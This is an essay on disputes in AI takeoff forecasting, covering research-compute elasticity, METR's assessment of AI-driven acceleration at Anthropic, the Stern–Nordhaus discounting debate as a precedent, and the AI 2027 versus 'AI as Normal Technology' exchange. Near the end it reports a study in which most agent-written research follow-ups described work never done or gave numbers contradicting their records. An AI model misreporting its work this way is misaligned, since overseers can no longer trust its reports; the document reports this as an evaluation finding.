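Another approach appears to make the elasticity unimportant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a set of tasks. An explosion requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and the cost of running AI on the automated tasks to fall quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. Uncertainty about falling costs accounted for 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurred, while uncertainty about the elasticity accounted for 2%.

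But this elasticity is between research tasks, and "compute" means the chips that run automated researchers. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out the compute that experiments need. The 2% therefore can't be used to judge whether experiments would hold back an explosion, even though the paper's range for the elasticity comes partly from the same literature.

Tadepalli also compares published estimates of the returns to software research. Davidson and a co-author had a central estimate of 1.2 from computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Erdil and colleagues had a central estimate of 0.83 from computer chess, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. Both ranges include values above and below 1, so neither side's estimate rules out the other side's conclusion.

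### Evidence from inside a company

In autumn 2026, METR had access to Anthropic that academic economists lacked. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

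According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot use it to estimate the elasticity. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments might have.

Three weeks later, Tadepalli argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Accounting for this extra compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling the pace of progress requires effective labour to rise about 3.5-fold if compute for experiments stays fixed, but only to double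 if compute rises by the same factor.

This formula has an elasticity of exactly 1, so it assumes an answer to the original dispute, although Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on this assumption. More importantly, data from a company that keeps adding chips cannot show what would happen if it stopped. METR's finding is good evidence that AI research can speed up a lot under present conditions, but a software-only explosion would have to continue when compute no longer keeps pace.

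### The debate in November 2026

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree most about the software-only singularity. It assumes a fixed pool of compute, so the elasticity bears directly on it. When Erdil explained his 10–20% figure on Patel's podcast, he did not give a value for the elasticity. He called the evidence too weak, which is fair, given that estimates run from below zero to 2.58.

Erdil's range also overlaps with the 10–40% that Davidson gave in 2025, even though they are on opposite sides of the compute argument. The forecasts are not for the same event, because Erdil's covers only the next three years and Davidson's had no deadline.

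Forecasts changed over this period. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that Erdil, then at Epoch AI, expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth. His median for full automation is now 2040. Full automation is a different milestone and, if anything, a more demanding one, so his timeline has probably shortened by more than a decade.

Patel's forecast changed more, and more quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), published two weeks before the debate, Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, having previously forecast that it was at least the better part of a decade away. Patel's reasons were AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check, and evidence such as METR's that AI is already speeding up AI research. Davidson's views had also changed because of METR's report, though mainly on timelines.

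There seems to be no published case of anyone changing a forecast because of an estimate of the elasticity. But naming the parameter led, within about a year, to new data and specific proposals for experiments. It also showed that people who disputed one number had different quantities in mind, and that the spending share and the returns to research mattered too.

The last topic in Patel's debate was whether AI research is easy to check. Verifying a mathematical proof takes little compute, so progress in mathematics does not have to wait for more chips. But if a new method's benefit appears only in training runs nearly as large as those for the largest models, checking it takes the compute that Erdil's side expects to be scarce.

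## A precedent from climate economics

Climate economists have argued over shared equations for much longer than AI forecasters have. In their best-known dispute, one side ran the other's numbers through its own model. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, asked Nicholas Stern to review the economics of climate change. Stern had been chief economist of the World Bank, and Ackerman noted in *Debating Climate Economics* (2007) that little in Stern's background suggested a radical report.

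The Stern Review came out in late 2006 and called for large emissions cuts almost at once, of about 3% a year. It put the cost at about 1% of economic output. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who had pioneered joint models of climate and the economy, favoured a "policy ramp" that starts with modest cuts and tightens over the decades. On this view, people today should not give up a lot to protect descendants who will probably be much richer.

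### The Ramsey rule

Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents damage much later. To compare the two, economists use a *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which they mark down future gains and losses. The usual formula goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

discount rate = pure time preference + elasticity of marginal utility × consumption growth

*Pure time preference* is how much less people's welfare counts for each year further in the future they live, purely because of the delay. The *elasticity of marginal utility* is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If it is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if it is 2, a quarter as much.

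Espagne, Perrissin Fabert and colleagues (2012), in *Disentangling the Stern/Nordhaus Controversy*, work out the rate for both sides, assuming that consumption grows by 1.3% a year:

Stern: 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%

Nordhaus: 1.5% + 2 × 1.3% = 4.1%

At Stern's rate, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $25 today, compared with less than $2 at Nordhaus's. Pure time preference accounts for 1.4 of the 2.7 percentage points between the two rates, and the elasticity accounts for the other 1.3.

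A simple test by the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman shows how this affects policy. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, asks whether to spend 1% of output now to prevent damage worth 5% of output in a hundred years. The benefit for each dollar of cost is

5 × e^(100 × (growth − discount rate))

Weitzman compared Stern's rate with a conventional 6%. The table applies the same formula to Nordhaus's values, with growth at 1.3%.

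| Pure time preference | Elasticity | Discount rate | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern) | 1 (Stern) | 1.4% | $4.50 |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 1 (Stern) | 2.8% | $1.10 |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 2 (Nordhaus) | 2.7% | $1.20 |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 2 (Nordhaus) | 4.1% | $0.30 |

Someone using Stern's values for the two parameters would reject the spending only after switching both to Nordhaus's. Someone using Nordhaus's values would approve it after switching either one to Stern's.

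### Nordhaus runs Stern's numbers

Nordhaus tried the swap in a full model. DICE, which he had developed since the early 1990s, combines a model of economic growth with a simple model of the climate and finds the carbon price that gives the highest total welfare. In the *Journal of Economic Literature*, Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, reported that DICE with its usual settings gave a price of $35 per ton of carbon in 2015. When he entered Stern's near-zero time preference and lower elasticity, the price rose to $360. (Per ton of carbon dioxide, these prices are about $10 and $98.)

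This was a real parameter swap between prominent opponents on the question they disagreed about. Changing only two inputs in DICE multiplied the recommended carbon price by ten. Nordhaus concluded that Stern's case for extreme immediate action depended decisively on discounting.

He also ran a third version that kept Stern's near-zero time preference but raised the elasticity until the model again matched market returns on investment. The carbon price fell back almost to where it had started. Under the Ramsey rule, with time preference at 0.1% and growth at 1.3%, an elasticity of about 3.1 brings the discount rate back to 4.1%. So a person can agree with Stern that all generations matter equally and still favour Nordhaus's gradual start. The dispute was more about whether the discount rate has to match market returns than about pure time preference.

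### Ethics or markets

Stern thought it did not. He argued that the only good reason to give future people's welfare less weight is that they might never exist. His rate of 0.1% a year implies a 90% chance that humanity survives the next century. Read the same way, Nordhaus's 1.5% would imply a 22% chance.

Nordhaus chose his figure to fit the preferences people reveal when they save and invest, not to forecast extinction. Weitzman, who mostly agreed with him on this point, calculated that people with Stern's preferences would save nearly all their income, which nobody does. Weitzman also objected to economists replacing the public's ethical judgments with their own.

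However, neither principle leads to a single number. Beckerman and Hepburn, in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, point to a tradition going back to David Hume that allows people to care more about those close to them, which would justify a positive rate on ethical grounds. Markets also give more than one rate. Weitzman puts the return at about 1% on safe government bills and about 7% on shares, and the right choice depends on whether climate damage will be worst when the economy is doing well. He could make the standard theory fit both returns only by using absurd values, with a pure time preference of 151% a year and an elasticity of 150.

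Economists had known about this crux for over a decade. In the early 1990s, William Cline argued for strong action using a discount rate of 1.5%, and Nordhaus objected to it then too. Weitzman describes the argument over Stern's rate as a repeat of the one over Cline's. The swap did not end the argument. Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, still held that much of the discounting debate contained serious analytical errors, partly because economists had overlooked problems with market information.

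People cannot determine by measurement how much they ought to care about their great-grandchildren. Many parameters in AI forecasting, such as the doubling time of the time horizon and the returns to software research, can in principle be measured because they are facts about the world, even if nobody has measured them well.

### What the swap hid

Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about matters of fact, and swapping only the discounting inputs could not show how much those disagreements mattered. Espagne and colleagues therefore put both sides' views into a third model, RESPONSE. They varied three inputs: discounting, how fast clean technology gets cheaper, and *climate sensitivity*. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they set at 3 °C for Nordhaus and 4 °C for Stern. Using two values for each input gave eight runs, four of which are shown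 here.

| Assumptions | Initial carbon cost, per ton of CO₂ | Best path for emissions cuts |
|---|---|---|
| All Nordhaus's | $5 | 16% in 2010, rising to 25.5% by 2130 |
| Nordhaus's, with Stern's discount rate | $36 | About half by 2130 |
| Stern's, with Nordhaus's discount rate | $7 | Start in 2050, complete in 2090 |
| All Stern's | $45 | Start in 2020, complete in 2070 |

Discounting accounts for $31 of the $40 gap in carbon cost if it is changed first, and for $38 if it is changed last. So Nordhaus had found the main crux for the carbon price. But someone who adopted only Stern's discount rate would still be cutting just half of emissions in 2130, sixty years after Stern would have eliminated them all. That difference comes mostly from how fast the cost of clean technology is assumed to fall. Every run reached full decarbonisation by 2100 when Espagne and colleagues assumed a fast fall,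 and none got past 55% by 2130 when they assumed a slow one.

The reconstruction is approximate, since RESPONSE gave results about half as high as Nordhaus's own recommendations when run with his inputs. Espagne and colleagues also go too far when they conclude that time preference is not the dominant influence. They base this partly on the finding that a 1% increase in climate sensitivity changes the carbon cost more than a 1% increase in time preference does. But Stern's climate sensitivity is only a third higher than Nordhaus's, while their time preferences in RESPONSE differ by a factor of 28.

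Critics also disputed Stern's damage estimates. Tol and Yohe (2006) accepted that a very low discount rate was debatable but accused the Review of counting risk twice and of assuming that societies would stay equally vulnerable to climate change for two centuries or more. Weitzman put the usual estimates of damage in a century at 0–3% of output, against the Review's 5%, and thought its estimate of the cost of cutting emissions might be too low by a factor of two. In his simple test, these objections matter less than the discount rate. With Stern's rate, damage of 3% and costs of 2% still give a benefit of about $1.40 per dollar spent, whereas with Nordhaus's rate the benefits are smaller than the costs even on Stern's figures. If damage is below 1%, at the bottom of the range, the benefits are smaller than the costs at either rate.

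Weitzman's more fundamental objection was that both sides focused on the middle of the range of possible outcomes. From the climate projections of the time, he estimated roughly a 3% chance of more than 6 °C of warming within a century, which would make the planet unlike any humans have known. Nobody can estimate the probability of such extremes well, because they are too rare to leave much data. In his analysis, that uncertainty makes the tail of the distribution so thick that, in theory, the expected value of a little extra consumption in the worst cases has no upper limit, and the decision becomes how much insurance to buy against those cases.

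The Ramsey rule helps show what the DICE swap missed. If a catastrophe made consumption shrink by 1% a year, Nordhaus's settings would give a discount rate of 1.5% − 2 × 1% = −0.5%, so future losses would count for more than present ones. A high elasticity therefore weakens the case for early cuts in a model where people keep getting richer, but can strengthen it in a model that includes disasters that might make them much poorer.

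Weitzman suspected that fear of catastrophe was the real reason for the Review's urgency and had entered the calculation through "the back door" as a low discount rate. If he was right, the swap identified the input that produced Stern's carbon price but not Stern's reason for wanting early action. Even if Stern had accepted a market rate, he might have made the same case in another way. Weitzman recommended a gradual ramp and serious research into early warnings and emergency responses.

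### A compromise rate

Experts turned out to agree more about the discount rate than the dispute suggested. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed economists who had published on the subject, and 185 gave numerical answers. Their recommended long-term rates ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. When asked which rates they would be comfortable recommending, 77% gave a range that included 2%. Of the respondents, 58% accepted Stern's rate of 1.4% and 31% accepted Nordhaus's, which the paper puts at 4.5%.

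The survey asked about a rate for benefits already adjusted for risk, whereas Nordhaus based his figure on returns to ordinary investment, so the survey does not directly measure support for his figure. It still shows why asking for acceptable ranges is useful, because a list of the economists' single best estimates would have made them look much further apart.

The experts had not settled how much ethics and markets should each count in choosing a rate. On average they gave ethical considerations 62% of the weight, and 80% thought that both should count. Someone who relied only on ethics would typically recommend a rate 2 percentage points lower than someone who relied only on markets. The Ramsey rule did not describe their views well. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own inputs into the formula, the average result was 3.5%, compared with the 2.3% that the experts recommended.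 The formula matched the expert's own recommendation for only 36 people. Many of the others mentioned factors that the simple formula omits, such as uncertainty about growth or the increasing scarcity of nature. Two economists could therefore agree on every input to the formula and still recommend different rates.

In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023) found strong support for a 2% discount rate among philosophers as well as economists, though only 29 philosophers took part, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*. In an updated version of DICE, the experts' views on discounting supported policies in line with the United Nations climate targets. The two professions still differed over how ethics should enter the analysis.

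A person who cannot decide between the two sides also has a reason to choose about 2%. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1.4% or 6%. Damage of $100 in a century is then worth either $25 or 25 cents today, an average of about $12.50. Weitzman points out that this corresponds to a rate of about 2%, well below the midpoint of 3.7%, because the higher rate adds almost nothing to the average. Economists can use this argument to choose a policy without deciding who was right. Neither survey followed the same people over time, so the results are not evidence that anyone on either side changed their mind.

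### Making models comparable

Nordhaus could run Stern's discounting inputs in DICE because the two sides had much in common. The Review's model, PAGE, was built much like DICE. In both, the economy produces emissions, and the resulting climate change damages the economy. Both sides expected similar growth, and both expected 4 °C of warming to cost a few percent of output, though Stern also published higher estimates. The Review stated its discounting inputs, and DICE had parameters for them. Most importantly, both sides accepted that it was reasonable to judge a climate policy by adding up discounted welfare.

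Even so, the Review's advice depended only loosely on PAGE. Weitzman found the link "elusive, frustrating, and ultimately unsatisfactory", because the Review relied on the model for some numbers but also argued that warming beyond about 3 °C was too dangerous whatever the models showed. Changing the discount rate in DICE could not test that argument.

Energy economists had been working on ways to compare models since 1976, when Stanford University set up the Energy Modeling Forum. Nordhaus kept the equations fixed and changed the inputs, whereas the Forum often gives several teams the same inputs, such as assumptions about economic growth, and compares their models' results. Suppose two forecasts of energy use are 60% apart when each team uses its own inputs, but 10% apart when both use the same ones. Most of the gap then came from the inputs, and the teams can look for the rest in their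 equations. In *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights*, Huntington, who worked on the Forum's studies, also discusses letting modellers choose their own baselines and adding diagnostic cases, which change one condition to see how each model responds.

Sweeney (1983) writes in *Energy Model Comparison* that the benefits of comparing models include finding errors, clarifying disagreements and helping people choose a model. He also recommends "modeling-the-model", or building a simpler version that explains why a large model behaves as it does. Kwa's 8-parameter version of the AI Futures Model does something similar.

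By 1982 the Forum had started seven studies, on subjects including coal, world oil and the economic effects of energy shocks. One examined a single parameter, how strongly total energy demand responds to price. Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney (1982), in *Modeling for insights, not numbers*, drew on this experience to argue that precise-looking projections are not the main purpose of a policy model. They reported that a preoccupation with detailed numbers had made large models less influential in important decisions. The teams learned about each question by interpreting the results within a simplified framework they could all follow.

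AI forecasters could run a similar study by running the AI Futures Model and Epoch AI's GATE with the same growth in computing power and the same returns to software research. If the forecast dates moved close together, the modellers could concentrate on measuring those two inputs. If the dates stayed far apart, the modellers could next compare how each model determines whether AI can do a job, since one uses measured abilities and the other uses an estimate of the computing power required.

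## Skeptics who reject the models' framework

Nordhaus and Stern could use one model to argue because they agreed on what a good climate policy should maximise. Some skeptics of fast AI progress have a more basic disagreement with takeoff models, because they think the quantities in them, such as effective compute, do not determine how much or how soon AI will change the world.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, took this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. The essay came out in the same month as *AI 2027*, and many readers have treated the two as opposites.

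### Two accounts of what limits AI

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long causal chain between what AI can do and its effects on society. Developers improve models and turn them into products. Users then learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, and more capable models do not remove the limits on later stages. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep improving quickly. They tell readers not to count a disappointing release as evidence for their view, or a breakthrough as evidence against it.

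They also think AI often has to learn from the real world, which takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to repeatedly improve the cars, test them in slightly harder conditions and collect data, and because mistakes could kill people.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most important adopters are the AI companies, which face little regulation and already use their newest models. Once AI automates research there, it expects capabilities to grow so fast that AI can help clear the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of looking only at the most cautious users. Hospitals have been slow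 to adopt software that predicts sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions.

The two sides disagree about the present as well as the future. According to one study, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasised the low share of working hours. The *AI 2027* team replied that time spent is a poor measure of importance, because an official could get a whole tariff policy from AI in one session.

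Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the *AI 2027* team about what their main disagreement is. The team says it is AI self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor had barely discussed. They think AI cannot overcome external bottlenecks by improving its own design, so most of their argument would stand even if AI automated AI research, though they concede that this would make them more likely to be wrong.

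### A two-day search for disagreements

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research. Kapoor attended, along with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. Over two days they looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

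Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its main forecasts concerned "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Until then, they expected AI to be mostly a tool that could not work alone for long. They also expected that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole only moderately, because another part would become the bottleneck.

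These skeptics thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029. They thought the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, and that AI would be unable to discover new science independently.

This agreement was weaker than it appeared. The three *AI 2027* authors had median dates for strong AGI between 2030 and 2035, and acknowledged that they barely agreed with the forecast for 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

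Even shallow agreement makes crux questions hard to find. When both sides give an event the same probability, neither can expect the outcome to change the other's mind. If both give AI a 10% chance of discovering new science by early 2029, both would be equally surprised if it happened, and they could still draw different conclusions from it.

*When AI Builds AI*, the workshop's report (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason. Participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. Some expected AI to take over a growing share of research until nothing was left for people and progress accelerated explosively. Others expected much the same automation to fizzle out because each improvement would yield too little. Others thought a few hard-to-automate tasks would hold back the rest, an effect computer scientists call *Amdahl's law*. On the "expanding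 pie" view, researchers would keep discovering new work that only people could do.

A simple case shows why early data cannot separate these pictures. Suppose AI does some share of the research instantly while people do the rest at their usual pace:

speedup = 1 / (1 − share automated)

Automating half the work doubles its speed, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. Someone who expects an explosion and someone who relies on Amdahl's law can agree on both figures but disagree only about whether AI will ever do the last 10%.

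Each side can also explain away evidence against its view. People who expect fast progress can blame poor software tools when AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard. If AI automates more tasks, those who expect slow progress can say the tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the dispute in advance.

### The shared forecasts in 2026

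A mathematical result challenged the forecast about new science within six months. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). This was an important discovery, and both sides had thought a model was unlikely to make one even by a date more than two and a half years later. However, people had chosen the problem, and someone could argue that mathematics is not science.

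Both sides had been too pessimistic about AI, so the result did little to show which was right. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that a breakthrough should not count against them. On 10 November 2026 both sides published new assessments, and neither side's main argument was based on mathematics.

METR's report on Anthropic influenced the *AI 2027* team more than any other single source. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo had estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, which is hard to reconcile with the joint forecast about strong AGI.

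Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they saw a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. The Erdős result is in the first category, because mathematicians can check a proof.

Their evidence came from what they call *shadow evaluations*. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use per question, along with computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded what the agents wrote.

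The agents did all the engineering without human help, which is already some evidence against the joint forecast that AI would not work alone for long. But the graders gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study.

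Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had their own answers to the same questions. One expert quoted in Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article from the publisher of *Nature*, thought tighter software controls on the agents would fix some of the problems. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with a different model and its own software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

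Larger tests had similar results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gains. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had agents write 135 follow-ups to scientific papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None met all the conditions set by the scientists who had proposed the topics, and 114 of the 135 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted their own records. The joint forecast about new science had therefore been more accurate so far outside mathematics.

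These failures are compatible with METR's finding that AI is speeding up research. By the formula above, a speedup of 1.7 times requires AI to do only 41% of the work, and much of that could be engineering. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will take over the rest in 2027, while Kapoor and colleagues see no sign yet that it can. This is the kind of large near-term disagreement the workshop failed to find, so evidence from 2027 could be much more informative than either side expected in 2025.

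### Why a middle ground is hard to find

Narayanan and Kapoor warned in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that a compromise between the two positions, such as expecting superintelligence in 2040 and moderately slow adoption, may be inconsistent. They regard the positions as complete worldviews with different assumptions, vocabularies and ways of reading evidence. If their own view is wrong, they expect it to be completely rather than slightly wrong.

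The *AI 2027* team kept asking Narayanan and Kapoor to describe 2035, 2045 or whichever year AI would have transformed the world. They answered that such scenarios make sense only in the *AI 2027* worldview. They compared themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have planned for factories but could not have predicted computers.

The AI Futures Project therefore had to guess, inferring from the Industrial Revolution analogy that Narayanan and Kapoor might expect 50 to 100 years to pass before anything more dramatic happened. It acknowledged that they had never given such an estimate. A parameter swap isn't fair if one side has made up the other's number. The group also argued that a crisis 50 years away would still justify some preparation now.

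The two sides interpreted even a concrete prediction differently. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think the best human forecasters are already close to the limit that chance imposes. The *AI 2027* authors saw no reason why that limit should be at the human level, since better people and better tools had repeatedly broken earlier records. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they count tools, including AI, as part of human ability. A contest between AI and people could test the prediction only if both sides agreed which tools the people may use.

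### What podcast guests disagree about

No model of AI progress could reconcile the two sides if they differed mainly in their values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) tested whether values were the main difference among a wider group, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast up to March 2026. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects and the premises behind each, including some the speakers left unstated. Two models did each task separately, and a third combined their answers. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196.

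The models sorted premises into five types, then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different speaker. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent. The models searched for *root* disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
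|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact about the present | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% |

(Definitions make up the remainder.)

Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could make a failure recoverable. Disputes about jobs were similar, in that almost half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. In disputes about AI companions, people argued more about values and about what counts as a real relationship, but the sample was too small to confirm the difference.

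Guests left more than 40% of their value judgments unstated, so the models may have missed some conflicts. The guests also could not clarify their views to one another. Participants in FRI's collaboration could, and it also traced the dispute more to worldviews and expectations than to morals. Most of the argument therefore seems to be about causes, which researchers can investigate.

### Turning the skeptics' claims into parameters

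Adoption delay looks like the easiest claim to convert. But the two sides disagree about whether powerful AI would shorten the delay as well as about its length, so a model needs both:

years to large effects = years to powerful AI + delay × (1 − share of delay that AI removes)

Suppose Maya expects powerful AI in 2 years and Leo expects it in 10. Both think institutions would normally take 30 years to adapt. Maya thinks powerful AI would remove 90% of this delay, while Leo thinks it would remove none. So Maya expects large effects in 5 years, and Leo expects them in 40. Of the 35 years between their forecasts, 8 come from their disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive and 27 from their disagreement about how much of the delay it would remove.

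The AI Futures Model stops at superintelligence, so it could help Maya and Leo only with the 8 years. Better data on time horizons would not help with the rest. Researchers could get some evidence on that by checking whether hospitals or courts adopt more capable systems faster than weaker ones. They would still learn little about AI far more capable than today's, which is what Maya has in mind.

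Dependence on real-world data also splits into two quantities. The AI Futures Project noted that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and treated data efficiency as "a parameter to enter into the models". For skills that require trial and error, however,

time to learn = successive trials needed × time per trial

If a skill takes 20 trials of six months each, an AI needs ten years to learn it. If the AI were four times as data-efficient, it would need five trials, or two and a half years. But Narayanan and Kapoor are also concerned about the length of each trial, which may depend on how long a drug takes to work or how much risk a society will accept. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring both data efficiency and how well training in simulation carries over to reality. Simulations could shorten each trial, but only in fields where they are accurate enough.

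The gap between benchmarks and useful work is the most promising candidate, because *AI 2027* accepts that the gap exists and says the disagreement is only about its size. Lifland and colleagues partly included the gap in their model in August 2026, when they added an input for coding uplift. Uplift measures usefulness more directly than test scores do, but only for programmers at AI companies. It is little evidence of whether AI can choose a research question or run a hospital department.

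Expressing the skeptics' position as model inputs would lose part of it. Narayanan and Kapoor offer their view partly as advice, since they think people can choose how to deploy AI. Entering 30 years for the adoption delay treats that choice as a prediction. Running the model once for each policy would recover part of what they mean, but someone would still have to estimate how each policy changes the delay.

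A deeper problem is that the models ask when powerful AI will arrive separately from when it will be adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor see strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, which would emerge only through long use in the world. They do not think a company could build it in a laboratory and release it afterwards. By entering "10 years" for powerful AI and then adding an adoption delay, Leo has accepted the other side's assumption that powerful AI comes first and adoption follows. A nested model could include both orders by letting deployment feed back into capability. The skeptics would then have to estimate how strong that feedback is, and they may reasonably answer that nobody knows.

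### The promised metrics

The Asterisk essay ended by saying that its authors were working together on metrics that would show early on whether the world was heading for *AI 2027* or for AI as a normal technology. A year later, they do not seem to have published a joint set.

The closest substitute is the list of indicators in the CSET report, which Larsen co-wrote. It includes how companies divide research spending between staff and AI, the size of the tasks they delegate to AI, and whether researchers keep finding new work that AI cannot do. Most of this information is internal to the companies. The report also describes a ladder of research skills, from engineering up to setting a research direction. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and they warned that evidence about the highest skills might appear only shortly before full automation.

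Each side has meanwhile developed its own measures. *AI 2027* tracks coding uplift and the pace of AI research, while Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with better models. Shadow evaluations could serve both sides because they test the upper rungs. Anyone who expects AI to replace human researchers in 2027 should expect agents to start passing these evaluations soon. If agents were still failing badly at the end of 2027, that would count heavily against the *AI 2027* forecast. If agents passed, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up their doubts about automated research, but they could still expect hospitals, courts and governments to change slowly.
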